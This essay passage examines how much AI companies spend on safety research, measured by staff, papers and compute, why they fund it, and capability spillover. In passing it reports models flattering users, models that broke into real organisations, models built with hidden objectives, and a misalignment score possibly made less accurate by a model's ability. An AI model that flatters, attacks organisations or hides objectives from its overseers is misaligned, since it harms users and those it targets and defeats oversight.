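The highest share is more than 17 times the lowest. McAleese counted earlier, so some of the difference between the two counts is real growth, but the decision to include or exclude a single team can change a count as much. Google's AI Responsibility team had about 90 people before the company moved it, and including them would have quadrupled his figure for DeepMind.

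Dividing by all employees also makes the share fall whenever a company hires more salespeople, though such hiring is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes research on its models. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

The trend is uncertain too. In McAleese's data, the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. A reader said that capability research seemed to be growing by 30% to 40%. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher falls by 7% to 14% a year. But McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding, so his data shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was.

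### Counting papers

Published papers are easier to count than staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified with the help of a language model. Of the 2,157 papers with at least one company author, 383 (18%) were about safety and reliability. The researchers also credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

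Counts of published papers probably overstate the share of effort that companies put into safety. A company has a strong reason to keep its methods for building better models secret and less reason to withhold a paper on jailbreaks. Suppose it completes 90 capability studies and 10 safety studies, then publishes 40 of the capability studies and 8 of the safety studies. Safety would make up 17% of its papers but only 10% of its research.

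Strauss and colleagues were more worried about the missing subjects. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas the researchers considered high-risk in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The companies had the equivalent of six papers on behaviour such as flattery, persuasion and addictive design. The researchers' keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some papers. Their data also end just before the spring 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which gave OpenAI a good reason to study the subject. Still, few outsiders could fill this gap without the companies' records of how people use their models.

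### Counting computing power

Computing power may be the best measure of a company's priorities, because science teams and training teams compete for the same processors. In the best-known promise, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. In May 2024, just after the team's leaders resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. About six people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. It was unclear whether OpenAI had meant to provide an equal amount each year or most of it near the end.

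Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the company had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled that every year, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2.5% in three years.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI itself took about 12%.

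One week is a small sample, and this one ended before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations, so the share may have risen since. The share also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. The company wants its embedded evaluators to monitor measurements like this one, which would make the measurements easier to trust. In 2023 a group of prominent researchers, including Bengio, called on companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, far more than 6%.

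In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure measures something different from the old 20% pledge. Monitoring checks what a model is doing at the moment, and a company can do a great deal of it without learning why models misbehave.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use all of their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their made-up example, a company uses 64% for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for other research, including safety, and 4% for classifiers that block misuse. If all of that other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its computing power, 6% of its research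 computing power, or, counting the classifiers, 8% of its computing power. A disclosure would therefore be much more useful if it included the whole breakdown.

A small share can still be a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a quarter of that went to research, and safety kept its 6% share of the research portion, safety researchers would have about $12 billion of computing power over the life of the contracts. The quarter is a guess, but even a much smaller fraction would give them far more than the CAN$300 million that LawZero has received from two governments.

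### Why companies pay for it

Anthropic has a legal reason to spend on research that may never earn a profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation. It has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty permits spending on safety but does not set an amount. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety.

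Google has no such charter and pays for this research anyway. Economists have studied the similar question of why companies fund basic science when competitors can read the results for decades. In 1959 Richard Nelson argued that a company with many different products is more likely to find a use for an unexpected discovery. His argument fits Google well, and it may now fit smaller AI companies too, since a single model serves so many purposes.

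Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company that does its own research is also better at recognising and using what outsiders discover. OpenAI, for example, could build on the discovery of emergent misalignment within months because it already employed interpretability researchers.

Research also helps companies recruit. In 2004 Scott Stern compared the job offers individual biologists received and found that employers who let them publish offered roughly a quarter less pay, which scientists were willing to accept for the chance to do science. The discount may be smaller for AI researchers because they earn so much, but a company bidding against rivals for the same few hundred people will still value anything that makes it more attractive to them.

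A reputation for safety can attract customers as well as staff, and critics say science teams provide cover by building that reputation. It can also give a company a reason to fund real work, because a public disaster caused by its model would do it more damage if it had sold itself as careful.

These motives are weaker when competitors gain too much from the results. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer examined 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015. They reported in 2021 that companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. DeepMind's six-month delay on publishing strategic papers fits this pattern. Findings about how models fail may be easier to share, unless they also help a rival build a better model.

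### Which research commercial motives favour

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked which kinds of safety research companies have commercial reasons to do. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They included only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

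| Approach | Papers | Commercial motives |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong: chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Mixed: it impresses recruits and may help design better models, but few customers notice |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Strong: customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong, though a company also gains from tests that are easy to pass |
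| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Weak: restraints could make AI agents less useful |
| Models built to show misalignment | 1 | Weak |

The other seven papers were about honesty, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and designs meant to be safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on risks from groups of interacting AI systems or on controlling models that might be working against their developers.

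The first four approaches in the table account for 69 of the 80 papers, so the research largely matches the companies' commercial incentives. Interpretability fits this pattern least well. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than commercial motives do. Regulation could strengthen or weaken the incentive for this work. Progress in interpretability would make it easier for a company to obey a law requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but it might also encourage governments to pass such a law.

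Evaluations are the clearest case of companies' motives leading to the wrong kind of work. Companies want tests that show their models are safe, and they may prefer to design the tests themselves so that regulators adopt ones their models can pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that paying an outside group does not fully solve this problem, because a company may hire whichever group sets the easiest test.

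They also expected companies to gain little new incentive to build misaligned models for study, and thought such work might progress slowly without outside money. But Anthropic has since built several such models, including the one with a hidden objective, and OpenAI has a team for this kind of work.

There are two plausible reasons the prediction failed. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of companies' staff and leaders, and a researcher worried about deception may study it even if it doesn't make the company money. The incentives may also have changed, since models that attack real organisations are a commercial problem. Anthropic's hidden-objective study came more than a year before those attacks became public, which favours the first explanation, at least in that case. Controlling untrusted models, by contrast, went from having no papers to being a routine expense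 once companies had agents to watch, and the commercial motive there is obvious.

### When findings make models stronger

Companies can use findings about models to build stronger ones, which is called capability spillover. Whether a project has this spillover is a partial test of whose interest it serves. A company would pay for a finding that improves its product even if it cared nothing about safety, so funding research that only lowers risks to the public is better evidence of concern for other people.

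Companies' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback looks self-interested by this test. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Anthropic's interpretability team found that small models copy patterns using components it called induction heads. When a word is repeated, an induction head locates its first appearance and makes the model more likely to predict the word that came next. For example, if a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. In 2022 the team argued that these heads might explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

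Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford used the finding to design a new kind of language model, H3. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. This gets expensive in long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary h of what it has read and updates it with each new token x:

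h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here A, B and C are tables of weights and y is the output. The amount of computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but state space models predicted language less well than transformers. To find out why, Fu's group tested small versions on an artificial task based on what induction heads do, in which the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. A transformer with two layers was right every time, while an earlier state space model was right about 36% of the time.

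The group then built a layer that could do this copying. From each token it computes three lists of numbers, Q, K and V, and combines them as follows:

output = Q × M(S(K) × V)

S passes on the K of the previous token, and M is a running memory. When the model reads "Lovelace", S supplies the K for "Ada", and the layer multiplies that K by the V for "Lovelace" and stores the result in M. When "Ada" appears again, its Q retrieves "Lovelace" from M. H3 scored 100% on the copying task, and a version that kept two ordinary attention layers predicted real text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. Mamba, a well-known design from 2023, built on H3.

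Fu's group clearly used Anthropic's finding, but it is harder to say how much it mattered. The researchers also used an older memory test that exposed much the same weakness, so they might have arrived at H3 without Anthropic's finding. Anthropic paid for the discovery, but the first people to build on it were academics whose designs any competitor could copy.

Other spillovers stay inside the company, as with Anthropic's repairs to its training environments in 2026.

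### Safety scores that rise with ability

A different problem arises when a company presents a stronger model as a safer one. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 study, using the word more narrowly than the companies' critics usually do. They ran dozens of models on standard tests of ability and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

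On some widely used tests, including one of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, the correlation between a model's score and its general ability was about 0.8, so a company could improve its score just by training a larger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models did worse because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that training larger models will not solve, and report how strongly any new safety test correlates with ability.

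The advice is sensible for choosing what to work on, but a test with a high correlation can still be useful. A truthful model is safer for someone asking about medicine, even if it became truthful through scale alone. A correlation across many models also does not show whether a particular research project made any of them more capable.

Ren's group was concerned that scores can reflect a model's ability instead of safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score in misalignment testing later raised another problem, because the model's greater ability may have made the score less accurate.

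### Useful findings are easier to adopt

Defenders of research with spillovers reply that companies rarely adopt a safety method that makes their models worse. A company that accepts a slower or less helpful model gives an advantage to rivals who don't. Nanda's conditions for getting a technique into a DeepMind product reflect the same pressure. Training on human feedback spread through the industry because it improved chatbots, and it also made them behave better.

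This is a good explanation of why companies adopt some methods, but an adopted method can still increase the total risk. If a technique makes a model 10% less likely to cause harm on each task, but also makes it so useful that people give it twice as many tasks, the expected harm rises by 80%. It is hard to tell whether human feedback has had this kind of effect, since nobody knows how quickly chatbots would have spread without it.

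Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that spillover also matters for promises like the one OpenAI made to Superalignment. In his economic model, a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The company loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless that research spills over into capability. When Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research early reduced the chance to 51%. These numbers depend on his assumptions and are not forecasts, but the spillover condition is a good reason to ask what a safety budget pays for as well as how large it is.

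Any rule that limits capability research must decide how to treat work that serves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capability research than too little, because companies could otherwise relabel their work to get around a limit. They would still exempt some narrowly defined safety research. An interpretability project that might also improve training could fail to qualify for that exemption. It would then draw on the same limited allowance as the company's next model.
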